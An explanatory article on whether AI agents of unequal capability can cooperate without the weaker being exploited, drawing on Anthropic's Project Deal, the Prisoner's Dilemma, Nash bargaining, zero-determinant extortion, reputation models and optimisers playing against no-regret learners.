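# Cooperation between AI agents of unequal strength and the exploitation of weaker agents

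## What cooperation, strength and exploitation mean

AI agents are programs, now mostly built on large language models, that pursue a goal for a person or a firm with little supervision. They search, write, buy and sell, and they increasingly make deals with other agents. The two agents in a deal are seldom equally capable. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees, and ran the market four times with different models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that a broken folding bike sold for $38 when Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, acted for the seller, and for $65 when the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5 acted for the same seller with the same buyer. Across the market, Opus agents got an average of $24.18 when selling to Haiku agents and $18.63 when selling to other Opus agents.

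Nobody forced these sales, and the seller who got $38 may well have preferred the money to the bike. Whether that seller did badly depends on what we compare the $38 with. The same difficulty arises when we ask whether cooperation between AI agents can last when some are more capable or better optimised for strategy, and whether the weaker ones can take part without being exploited. Game theorists and philosophers worked on versions of this question long before AI agents existed, and most current research on agents borrows their vocabulary.

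### The Prisoner's Dilemma and repeated play

The standard model of cooperation under temptation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) calls the payoffs below the "conventional values". The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

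| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Because defecting earns more whatever the partner does, game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The partner can reason the same way, so both defect and each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

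A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so. Ordinary trade has this structure, so any market has to overcome or avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each would most like to have both caps, so each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does. But if both keep their caps, the exchange they both wanted doesn't happen.

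Repetition helps cooperation because a player can respond to a partner's defection in later rounds. But if both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. (People do not behave this way. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not defect throughout.) Most modern work therefore leaves the number of rounds open and specifies a continuation probability, δ, the chance after each round that another follows.

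Against a partner that cooperates until the first defection and always defects afterwards, an agent that always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects at once gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating yields at least as much when δ is 1/2 or more, which means an expected length of at least two rounds. This low threshold explains much of the optimism about cooperation between selfish agents.

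Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The folk theorem, a result in game theory, implies that when players care enough about future payoffs, repeated play has equilibria with every level of mutual cooperation from none to full. These equilibria include permanent defection, as well as arrangements in which both players gain but one gains far more. A stronger player might be able to steer play towards an equilibrium that favours it.

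Many agents learn a strategy instead of reasoning their way to one. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training then adjusts the agent to make actions followed by higher reward more likely. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents learning independently in one-shot dilemmas tend to end up defecting, since defecting usually scores better against whatever the others are doing.

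### Bargaining and the disagreement point

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player two moves, but a negotiation usually allows many agreements that would be better for both sides than none, and the parties have to settle on one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, started from what each party gets if they do not cooperate, which later writers call the disagreement point. He set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The parties should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the outcome. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they should gain equally. Nash proved that the only rule satisfying these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

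Suppose the two agents, with the payoffs above, can make a binding deal and transfer payoff to each other like money. Mutual cooperation produces 6 in total, more than any other outcome. Without a deal, each expects 1 from mutual defection. If the weaker agent gets x, its partner gets 6 − x, and the rule picks the x that maximises (x − 1)(5 − x). That x is 3, so each agent gains 2 compared with having no deal.

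Now suppose the stronger agent has another partner waiting and would earn 3 if the talks failed. The product becomes (x − 1)(3 − x), which is largest at x = 2, so the weaker agent gets 2 and the stronger gets 4. Each gains 1 over its fallback. The stronger agent's better alternative shifted the split, even though neither side bargained harder.

Nash's assumptions exclude most of what makes unequal agents a problem. He took the two parties to be "equal in bargaining skill" and considered only cases in which neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A later version of his rule drops the assumption of equal skill by weighting the gains. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses this version, with a weight that stands for advantages such as patience, commitment and speed. If the stronger agent's weight is three quarters and both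 fallbacks are back at 1, it gets 3 of the joint gain of 4, and the final payoffs are again 4 and 2. The same unequal result can therefore come from a better fallback or from better bargaining, and one cannot tell which from the final payoffs.

### Three kinds of strength

A "capability gap" is the difference in ability between two agents that deal with each other. The term can hide the fact that agents may be strong in different ways.

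An agent may be stronger because it reasons better within the game, correctly working out what an offer is worth and what follows from accepting it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in which the buyer knew the demand for the product and the seller did not. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the strongest tier never did. Such losses can occur without any cunning by the other side. Not every extra ability counts as strength, though. Press and Dyson proved that in an indefinitely repeated game, a player who remembers the whole history has no advantage over one who remembers only the last round.

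An agent may also be better at predicting or steering its partner. Press and Dyson contrast a player that only adjusts its play to raise its own score with one that has a theory of mind, meaning it recognizes that its partner may change strategy in response to what it does. The first player may be extremely good at finding improvements and still lose out, because a partner who understands how it adjusts can make each improvement lead it further into a bad bargain.

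An agent can predict its partner well without being able to steer it to its own advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated the sale of a car on ten terms, from price to warranty. In some runs, one side received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The informed agents described these priorities accurately and early in their written reasoning, but they did not reliably get better deals. When only the seller had the information, the seller did worse than with no information and the buyer did better, because the seller often used its knowledge to accommodate the buyer. The two models tested date from 2025, so the finding may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

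The remaining kind of strength is power outside the game, meaning resources, independence, and the ability to do harm. An agent can have this power without being an intelligent negotiator. A small model acting for a retailer with fifty suppliers may hold a better position than a frontier model acting for a supplier with one customer. Mohseni's model covers bargaining between humanity and AI, but two of its quantities make sense for any unequal pair: how productive a party would be without the other, and how much it would lose if bargaining broke down into conflict.

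When conflict is damaging, a peaceful deal that both sides accept can still leave one of them worse off than if they had never met. Nash's original setting rules this out. Suppose the joint payoff is again 6, but if talks fail, the stronger agent can leave the weaker one with −5 while keeping 1 for itself. The rule now maximises (x + 5)(5 − x), where x is the weaker agent's payoff, and the best x is 0. The weaker agent is right to accept this deal, because refusing would leave it with −5, but it would have had 1 if the two had never dealt with each other. Mohseni makes the general point that bargaining guarantees each agent at least its payoff at the disagreement point, but not its no-interaction baseline.

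Distinguishing the kinds of strength matters because they call for different remedies. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable before a weaker model may sign it, which would stop an agent from accepting a loss because it miscalculated. But a rule against accepting less than 1 would only make the threatened agent in the last example refuse the deal and suffer the −5.

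### Three yardsticks for exploitation

In moral philosophy, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but the gains are divided unfairly. For agents whose payoffs are numbers, it helps to distinguish three measures.

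A *relative shortfall* occurs when the weaker agent ends with less than its partner. This is the easiest to observe, since it needs only the two final scores, but on its own it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. An agent that gets 2 while its partner gets 4 has a relative shortfall, but if they could have had 1 and 3 elsewhere, each has gained 1 from dealing with the other.

The weaker agent gets an *unfair share* when it receives less of the joint gain than a stated fairness standard would give it. The obvious standard is an equal split. If a seller would accept anything above $50 for a television and a buyer would pay up to $100, a price of $75 gives each a gain of $25. Suppose a worker's labor is worth $10 an hour to an employer, and the worker would accept anything above $2. If the employer pays $3, the employer gets $7 of the $8 joint gain and the worker gets $1. The worker is better off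 with the job, but many people would still call the wage exploitative.

Anyone who claims that one party exploits another has to state the standard they are using, because no single standard works in every case. Suppose someone sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert, who values staying alive at $1 million. The hiker gets 99.9% of the joint gain, so if fairness means equal shares, the hiker seems to be exploiting the seller, which is absurd. Partly for this reason, few current theories of exploitation rely on equal division. John Locke used the market price instead. By his standard, if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000. An equal split is easier to defend in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the desert, because the two players have the same choices and payoffs and neither arrives in need.

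A *net loss* occurs when the weaker agent ends up worse off than if it had not cooperated or dealt at all. The money-losing contracts that Liang and Xu counted are net losses for whichever side lost money. A net loss is the hardest of the three to excuse, but an agent that is free to stay away can avoid it by doing so.

These measures can give different results even in the simplest game. Press and Dyson discovered a strategy for repeated play that earns its user an average of 3.73 a round and leaves a fully cooperating partner with 1.91. Each would earn 1 from mutual defection, so the user gains 2.73 and the partner 0.91, a third as much. The partner's share is unfair by the equal-split standard, but the partner has no net loss. An agent that keeps cooperating with a constant defector does have a net loss, because it earns 0 when it would have earned 1 by defecting too. The table compares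 these cases with the bargains worked out above, taking an equal division of gains over the disagreement point as the standard of fairness and a payoff of 1 as the baseline for a net loss.

| Case | Weaker agent | Partner | Relative shortfall | Unfair share | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Partner could earn 3 elsewhere | 2 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Partner enforces an unequal split | 1.91 | 3.73 | Yes | Yes | No |
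| Partner always defects | 0 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner threatens to leave it at −5 | 0 | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row looks wrong because the division counts as fair even though the weaker agent loses 1 and its partner gains 5, compared with the payoffs they would have had without any dealings. It counts as fair because both agents gain 5 relative to a disagreement point that already includes the threat. If a fairness standard takes the disagreement point as given, anything the stronger agent can extract by making disagreement worse for the weaker one will count as fair.

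The bike sale is harder to classify than any row of the table. Selling for $38 was a net loss only if the bike was worth more than that to its owner. To work out an equal split, we would need to know the lowest price the seller would have accepted and the highest the buyer would have paid. The going price is a more practical standard, and the $65 sale in a parallel run suggests that the seller who got $38 received less than that. In real transactions, each side's share will often be similarly hard to measure.

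An agent can easily avoid all three harms if that is its only aim. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects never earns less than 1 or less than its partner, but it also never earns 3 from a partner that answers defection with defection. The question is therefore whether weaker agents can gain from cooperating and still stay safe, and the answer depends on which measure of harm one uses. An agent that accepts 1.91 while its partner takes 3.73 earns nearly double what it would have earned from mutual defection. It has cooperated safely with a stronger agent if harm is measured by net loss, but on exploitative terms if harm is measured by its share of the joint gain, which is only a quarter.

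## The case that a better strategist can enforce an unequal split

Press and Dyson proved that a single player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can dictate how the gains are divided, and that a partner who cares only about its own payoff does best to go along. An agent can take 3.73 points per round and leave its partner 1.91 using only a rule for choosing its next move, without any power outside the game. For decades, the study of repeated play had seemed to favour fairer rules. In a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, the winner among 14 submitted strategies was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move (Malik, *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2020). The writer William Poundstone observed in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012),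 an online discussion of Press and Dyson's paper, that almost everyone who wrote about the tournament result took it as support for fairness.

### Tying two payoffs together

Their proof uses memory-one strategies, which choose each move based only on the previous round. As noted earlier, this short memory is not a disadvantage. The previous round had one of four outcomes: both cooperated (CC), only the agent cooperated (CD), only the partner cooperated (DC), or both defected (DD). Apart from its opening move, a strategy is therefore defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome. For tit-for-tat, these are 1, 0, 1, 0, in that order.

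Press and Dyson derived their result with determinants, a tool of matrix algebra, which is why they named these strategies "zero-determinant". Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler proof that tracks how the agent's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. After CC or CD, the agent has just cooperated, so the change is its probability of cooperating next, minus 1. After DC or DD, it has just defected, so the change is its probability of cooperating next. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, whatever the partner does, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

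The agent picks the four probabilities, so it also picks the four changes. Suppose it sets the change after each outcome equal to

α × (own payoff) + β × (partner's payoff) + γ,

where α, β and γ are constants of its choosing. The changes average to zero, so this expression must average to zero as well:

α × (own average payoff) + β × (partner's average payoff) + γ = 0.

The two average payoffs now lie on a straight line that the agent chose alone. The partner's behaviour determines where on the line they fall but can't move them off it, even if the partner varies its strategy from round to round, because the result doesn't depend on the partner playing consistently. The only limit on the agent's choice of line is that all four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

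### The extortion condition

An extortioner wants its own gain over mutual defection to be a fixed multiple of its partner's. With the standard payoffs, mutual defection pays 1, so the condition is

own average payoff − 1 = χ × (partner's average payoff − 1).

Press and Dyson call χ (chi) the extortion factor. To enforce the condition, the extortioner takes its own gain in each outcome, subtracts χ times the partner's gain, and multiplies the result by a scale factor small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. For χ = 3, the scale factor can be anything up to 1/13, and Press and Dyson use the midpoint, 1/26.

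| Last round | Own gain over 1 | Partner's gain over 1 | Own gain − 3 × partner's | Times 1/26 | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner defects after about one in every six or seven rounds of mutual cooperation. It always defects after mutual defection, so its partner has to cooperate first.

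If the partner cooperates in every round, play switches between CC, which the extortioner leaves with probability 4/26, and DC, which it leaves with probability 7/26. In the long run, 7 rounds in 11 are CC and 4 in 11 are DC. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the partner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, the required ratio of three to one.

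The partner can't do better than this, because its gain is always a quarter of the joint gain, and full cooperation makes the joint gain as large as possible. A partner that tossed a fair coin in every round would average 1.52 and reduce the extortioner's average to 2.56. A partner that always defected would reduce both averages to 1.

Higher extortion factors give the extortioner more, but with diminishing returns. The table shows the averages when the partner cooperates fully.

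| χ | Extortioner | Partner | Rounds in which the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 64% |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 53% |
| Approaching infinity | 4.33 | 1 | 33% |

At the bottom of the table, the partner gains nothing from cooperating, so it has no reason to do so. An extortioner must therefore always let its partner gain something.

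Two agents can therefore cooperate on most moves while one of them takes most of the gain. At χ = 3, 82% of moves are cooperative, and the two agents together earn 5.64 a round out of a possible 6. An observer who saw only these figures might think the relationship was healthy, and could not tell that one agent takes three quarters of the gain. The missing 0.36 is lost because the extortioner can take more only by defecting, which destroys some of the joint payoff. In the bargains of the previous section, the parties could transfer payoff directly, so an unequal division wasted nothing.

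### Why a partner that only adapts gives in

Press and Dyson use the term "evolutionary" for a player that only adjusts its play to raise its own score. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two pioneers of evolutionary game theory, objected in the online discussion that such a player adapts rather than evolves, because evolution needs a population. Along the extortioner's line, whenever this player raises its own score, the extortioner's score rises three times as much.

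Suppose both agents are defecting, and the learner tries cooperating once. It gets 0 in that round instead of 1. With probability 7/26, the extortioner cooperates in the next round while the learner, back to defecting, gets 5. The extortioner then continues cooperating with probability 1/2 each round, so its cooperation lasts two rounds on average. The learner loses 1 by cooperating but gains an expected 28/13 afterward, a net gain of about 1.15, so it will cooperate more often. The extortioner's expected net gain is about 3.46.

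Press and Dyson simulated a learner that improved its strategy in small steps against an extortioner with χ = 5. They ran ten versions, varying how easily the learner could change each of its four probabilities, and in every one the extortioner ended with a payoff of 3.94 and the learner with 1.59. They did not prove that this must happen, but Chen and Zinger later did, as Mirani and McAvoy (2021) explain in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*. The proof covers every path along which the learner's payoff keeps rising, provided that the payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone add up to more than two defectors earn together and less than two cooperators earn together. The standard payoffs meet this condition, because they add up to 5, while two defectors earn 2 together and two cooperators earn 6.

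The guarantee does not extend to every social dilemma. Mirani and McAvoy found Prisoner's Dilemmas outside this range in which a learner gets stuck at a strategy that no small change improves, although a very different one would earn it more. The extortioner then misses its full reward too. The proof also assumes that the learner judges a strategy by its long-run average payoff. A learner that considered only the current round's payoff would learn to defect. Against this extortioner, both would then end up with 1, so the learner would avoid extortion but lose all the gains from cooperation.

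Extortion also depends on the game lasting long enough. In *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021) replaced the endless game with one that continues after each round with a fixed probability. They proved that the learner still ends up cooperating fully if this probability is high enough for the extortioner's strategy to exist. For χ = 3 and the standard payoffs, their equations require the extortioner to defect in the first round and put the threshold at 9/13, which means an expected length of 3.25 rounds. This is not much longer than the expected length of two rounds at which cooperation becomes worthwhile against a partner that never forgives a defection. But the learner must play many such games before it can tell which changes to its strategy raise its payoff, so this kind of extortion suits lasting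 or frequently renewed relationships better than isolated deals.

### Why understanding turns the game into an ultimatum

A partner with a theory of mind knows that the extortioner could change its strategy. Press and Dyson say that this partner faces an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The partner can reject the proposal by defecting, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for a lower χ.

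Refusing to give in can benefit the partner only if the extortioner is paying attention and willing to change. Once play has settled into mutual defection, the partner scores 0.91 less per round than it would by giving in, and the extortioner scores 2.73 less. If the extortioner eventually moved to χ = 1, the partner would score 3 a round instead of 1.91, so one round of fair cooperation would more than make up for one round of refusal. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusal merely hurts both players. A partner that understands everything but knows the strategy is fixed will therefore cooperate fully and accept 1.91, just as the unthinking learner does.

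The extortioner's advantage thus comes from choosing its strategy first and not changing it. Once someone has worked out the four probabilities, a trivial program could use them to extort a far more capable agent that keeps adapting to it. The case for extortion therefore depends on being "better optimised for strategy", which is different from being more intelligent.

An extortioner may find it hard to keep its strategy fixed. Once the partner cooperates in every round, the extortioner could earn 5 a round instead of 3.73 by always defecting, at least until the partner reacted. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that extortioners need to be stubborn for their success to last. They also found, as did Stewart and Plotkin (2013) in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, that extortion does poorly except in very small populations, because successful extortioners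 multiply and then meet one another.

To profit from extortion, a player also needs its partner to give in. Human partners often did in the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, and more than half of the extortionate computer players eventually averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. The result depended on long games and on people knowing that they faced a computer, which they presumably had little hope of shaming into a better offer.

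When both players understand the mathematics, zero-determinant strategies can also support a fair agreement. In one of Malik's examples, an agent that cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2 holds its partner's average at exactly 3, whatever the partner does. Press described a treaty in which each player does this for the other. Neither can then raise its own payoff by cheating, because the other player sets it, and each can lower the other's payoff as a penalty. This is a reason to think the danger comes from unequal knowledge between the players. Two agents that both know about these strategies can reach 3 each, whereas one that knows about them can average 3.73 against one that only adapts.

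### Reputation as a source of commitment

An extortioner whose strategy is not fixed has to convince others that it won't back down. Economists were studying this problem well before 2012. They compare a player's actual payoff with its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other side respond.

The classic example is a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, each of which decides once whether to enter the market. *Lecture 9* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the game in general form, which the following numbers fit. If a competitor stays out, the store earns 2 and the competitor 0. If the competitor enters and the store accommodates it, the store earns 0 and the competitor 1. If the store starts a price war, each loses 1. A store that could bind itself to fight would keep every competitor out and earn 2 each time, which is its Stackelberg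 value. Without such a commitment the threat is weak, because once a competitor has entered, the store does better by accommodating it than by fighting. If everyone knows which competitor is the last, the store will accommodate that one, and by the same backward reasoning as in the Prisoner's Dilemma it will accommodate all of them.

This changes if the store's opponents are even slightly unsure of its character. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied a long-lived player who faces a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all the earlier play. They proved that if the opponents assign any positive probability to the long-lived player being a type that always plays its Stackelberg strategy, then a sufficiently patient long-lived player gets at least close to its Stackelberg value in every Nash equilibrium.

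Wolitzky's version of the proof can be illustrated with the store's numbers. Suppose competitors start with a belief of 1 in 1,000 that the store is the kind that always fights. A competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is 1/2 or less. If the store then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the next competitor's belief that the store is the always-fighting type. Nine doublings raise the belief from 0.001 to 0.512, and a tenth would raise it above 1, which is impossible. So a store that always fights will face at most nine entrants, however long the game lasts, and after that it earns 2 every time. Nine early losses matter little to a patient store, and because it can always choose to fight every entrant, no equilibrium can leave it much worse off than if it did. Competitors stay out once they expect the store to fight the next entrant, even if they still doubt that it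 is the always-fighting type.

The result narrows the folk theorem's range of possible outcomes in favour of the player with the longer future. Commitment power harms the weaker side only if the most profitable commitment is a harmful one. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson's *Reputations in Repeated Games* (2013), a firm builds a reputation for high effort, which raises its own payoff from 1 to nearly 2 and its customers' payoff from 1 to 3. The chain store's competitors, by contrast, earn 0 when accommodation would have given them 1.

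In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reputation for cooperating doesn't help against opponents who play only once, because they will defect anyway. The strong player can profit from its reputation only if its partner cares about later rounds. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) studied a patient player whose partner is also patient, but less so. They assumed some noise, so that an intended move occasionally comes out as the other one. The more patient player can then secure nearly the highest payoff that leaves its partner with at least what the partner could guarantee itself. With the standard payoffs and very little noise, that payoff is 13/3, or about 4.33, which is also the limit that an extortioner's payoff approaches as χ grows.

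Celentani and colleagues suggest interpreting the difference in patience as a difference in numbers, with one player facing many partners who can all see its record. An AI agent that a large company uses to deal with thousands of small suppliers would fit that description if the suppliers' agents shared what they had seen. The noise matters because it occasionally triggers the strong player's punishments and rewards, so partners learn what they are. If moves are perfectly visible and nobody errs, a partner may never learn how the strong player responds to cooperation. In Wolitzky's example, the partner could reasonably suspect that the strong player will turn on it as soon as it complies, so it has no reason to comply.

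The advantage also depends on the difference in patience. When both sides are equally patient, each can hold out as long as the other, and the guarantee can fail even if they want the same outcome. Wolitzky cites Cripps and Thomas's result about a game in which both players get 1 if they choose the same particular action and 0 otherwise. Although each player might be committed to that action, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing. A reputation may also be temporary. If others see a player's actions only imperfectly, a player with a good reputation gains by occasionally breaking its own rule, and these lapses eventually destroy the reputation.

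Finally, a strong player needs enough future rounds to make up for what it loses at first by being tough. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that the standard results assume the game will probably last, although in many settings the short-lived players' own choices determine whether it does. A stronger agent has enough time if its supplier has nowhere else to go, but a supplier that can leave for good after one bad deal may end the relationship before the agent recovers its losses.

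## How a strategic agent can exploit one that is learning

An extortioner keeps to one strategy, but an agent that knows how its partner learns can sometimes earn more by changing its play partway through, first letting the partner form a habit and then exploiting it. Computer scientists study this with two players, a learner and an optimiser. The learner follows a fixed procedure that turns past results into its next move. The optimiser knows this procedure and plans its whole sequence of moves against it. The optimiser need not be the more intelligent of the two. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) note that a large corporation that has to publish its algorithm in advance is in the learner's position.

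### No-regret learning

Most of this research assumes that the learner has "no regret". To measure regret after T rounds, take what the learner would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, against the same moves by the optimiser, and subtract what it did earn:

regret = max over a of Σ u(a, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ).

Here u is the learner's payoff, xₜ and yₜ are the moves of the learner and the optimiser in round t, and a is the single action. An agent is a no-regret learner if its regret grows more slowly than T, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the optimiser does.

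Simple algorithms achieve this. One of them, exponential weights, gives each action a weight, raises it when the action would have given a high payoff, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. With k actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret per round is at most 2√(ln k / T), according to *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.02. The algorithm must randomize because an opponent that could predict every move could make the chosen action the wrong one every time.

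This guarantee is useful to a weak agent. If the agent can stay out of the deal, it will on average do about as well as it would by staying out, or better, so it avoids a net loss in the long run. But the guarantee does not cover how the two sides divide the joint gain.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, an optimiser can always get close to its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. The optimiser plays its best commitment in every round, and the learner settles on the best response. In some games, the optimiser can earn more than its Stackelberg value.

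### A game the learner loses without regret

In their example, the optimiser has two actions and the learner has three. Each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, for a payoff of 2. But if it commits to Bottom, the learner will respond with Mid. Right is a best response only if the optimiser plays Top at least half the time, and then the optimiser's average payoff from Right is 0 or less. If it plays Top nearly always, the learner chooses Left, which also gives the optimiser 0. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

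Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and plays the action with the highest total.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser's payoff per round | Running totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
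| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

After the switch to Bottom, Mid is the learner's best action, earning it 1 point a round. But Mid's running total starts the second half at −500 and only returns to zero in the last round. The learner plays Right in the meantime, and the optimiser collects 900 points, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game. That average approaches 1 as the bonus for Left is reduced below 0.1.

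The learner ends with a total of 0. Its best single action would also have earned 0, so its regret is zero. It met the standard but missed 450 points that it could have earned by playing Mid in the last 450 rounds.

Exponential weights and several other popular algorithms are open to this manipulation because they are "mean-based", meaning they rarely play an action whose running total is well below the highest. They shift between actions more gradually than the learner in the table, but in a long enough game the result is nearly the same.

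*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows the same trick working in a setting closer to employment. In one example, an employer gains 1 if an agent's project succeeds. The agent can make no effort, which never succeeds; a moderate effort, which costs it 1/6 and succeeds half the time; or a full effort, which costs it 1/2 and always succeeds. The employer pays the agent a share of the project's value only if it succeeds. The employer's best fixed share is either 1/3 or 2/3, and both leave it with an average of 1/3 a round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

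Suppose the employer instead pays a share of slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and then nothing for the next 600. In the first half, the agent makes a full effort and earns about 1/6 a round, for a total of about 100. When the pay stops, the agent's running total for moderate effort is also about 100. That total falls by only 1/6 a round, so moderate effort keeps looking better than idleness until the last round. The agent therefore works unpaid for 600 rounds, which wipes out its earlier gain and leaves it no better or worse off than if it had never worked. The employer earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, which is the entire joint gain of 500. Under a fixed share of 2/3, the agent would have earned 200.

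To do this, the employer has to know when the relationship will end. In the 1,000-round game, the optimiser would have earned nothing if play had stopped at round 500. If it had kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, it would have lost 2 a round once Mid took the lead. Guruganesh and colleagues proved for contracts that as the range of possible end dates widens, the employer can guarantee itself less of an advantage over the best fixed contract.

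### A stricter standard of regret

In the 1,000-round game, the learner's ordinary regret was 0 despite its mistake, because Mid's losses in the first half cancelled its gains in the second. Swap regret instead compares the learner with a version of itself that replaced one action with another every time, for example by playing Mid wherever it had played Right and leaving its other moves alone. This replacement would have earned the learner 450 more, so its swap regret is 450.

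A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero. One way to build such a learner is to run a separate no-regret algorithm for each action, which in effect keeps a separate record of the rounds in which the learner chose that action. When the learner moves from Left to Right, the record for Right is still empty, and as Hartline explains, its first entries already show that Mid would have been better. The learner soon moves to Mid, and the optimiser gets −2 a round instead of 2.

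Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser can't earn noticeably more than its Stackelberg value against any no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds where the learner played a particular action, that action must have been close to a best response to the average of the optimiser's moves over those rounds, because the learner has almost no swap regret. The optimiser could have committed to that mixture from the start and received the same response, so it can't have earned much more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds. This is true for each of the learner's actions, and therefore for the whole game.

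A learner needs low swap regret to hold an optimiser to its Stackelberg value in every game. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved that if a learning algorithm can incur a total swap regret of R, there is some game in which an optimiser can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value against it.

Any no-regret algorithm gives this protection to a learner with only two actions. The learner could have replaced every move with the first action, replaced every move with the second, or swapped the two actions throughout. The gain from swapping equals the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so if neither of those would have helped much, swapping wouldn't have either.

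The protection may take a long time to arrive, and until then a learner that ignores small losses can give the optimiser large gains. Hartline gives a game in which the wrong action barely lowers the learner's payoff but greatly raises the optimiser's. If the mistake lowers the learner's payoff by 0.01 and its swap regret is still 0.005 a round, the optimiser can earn 0.5 a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

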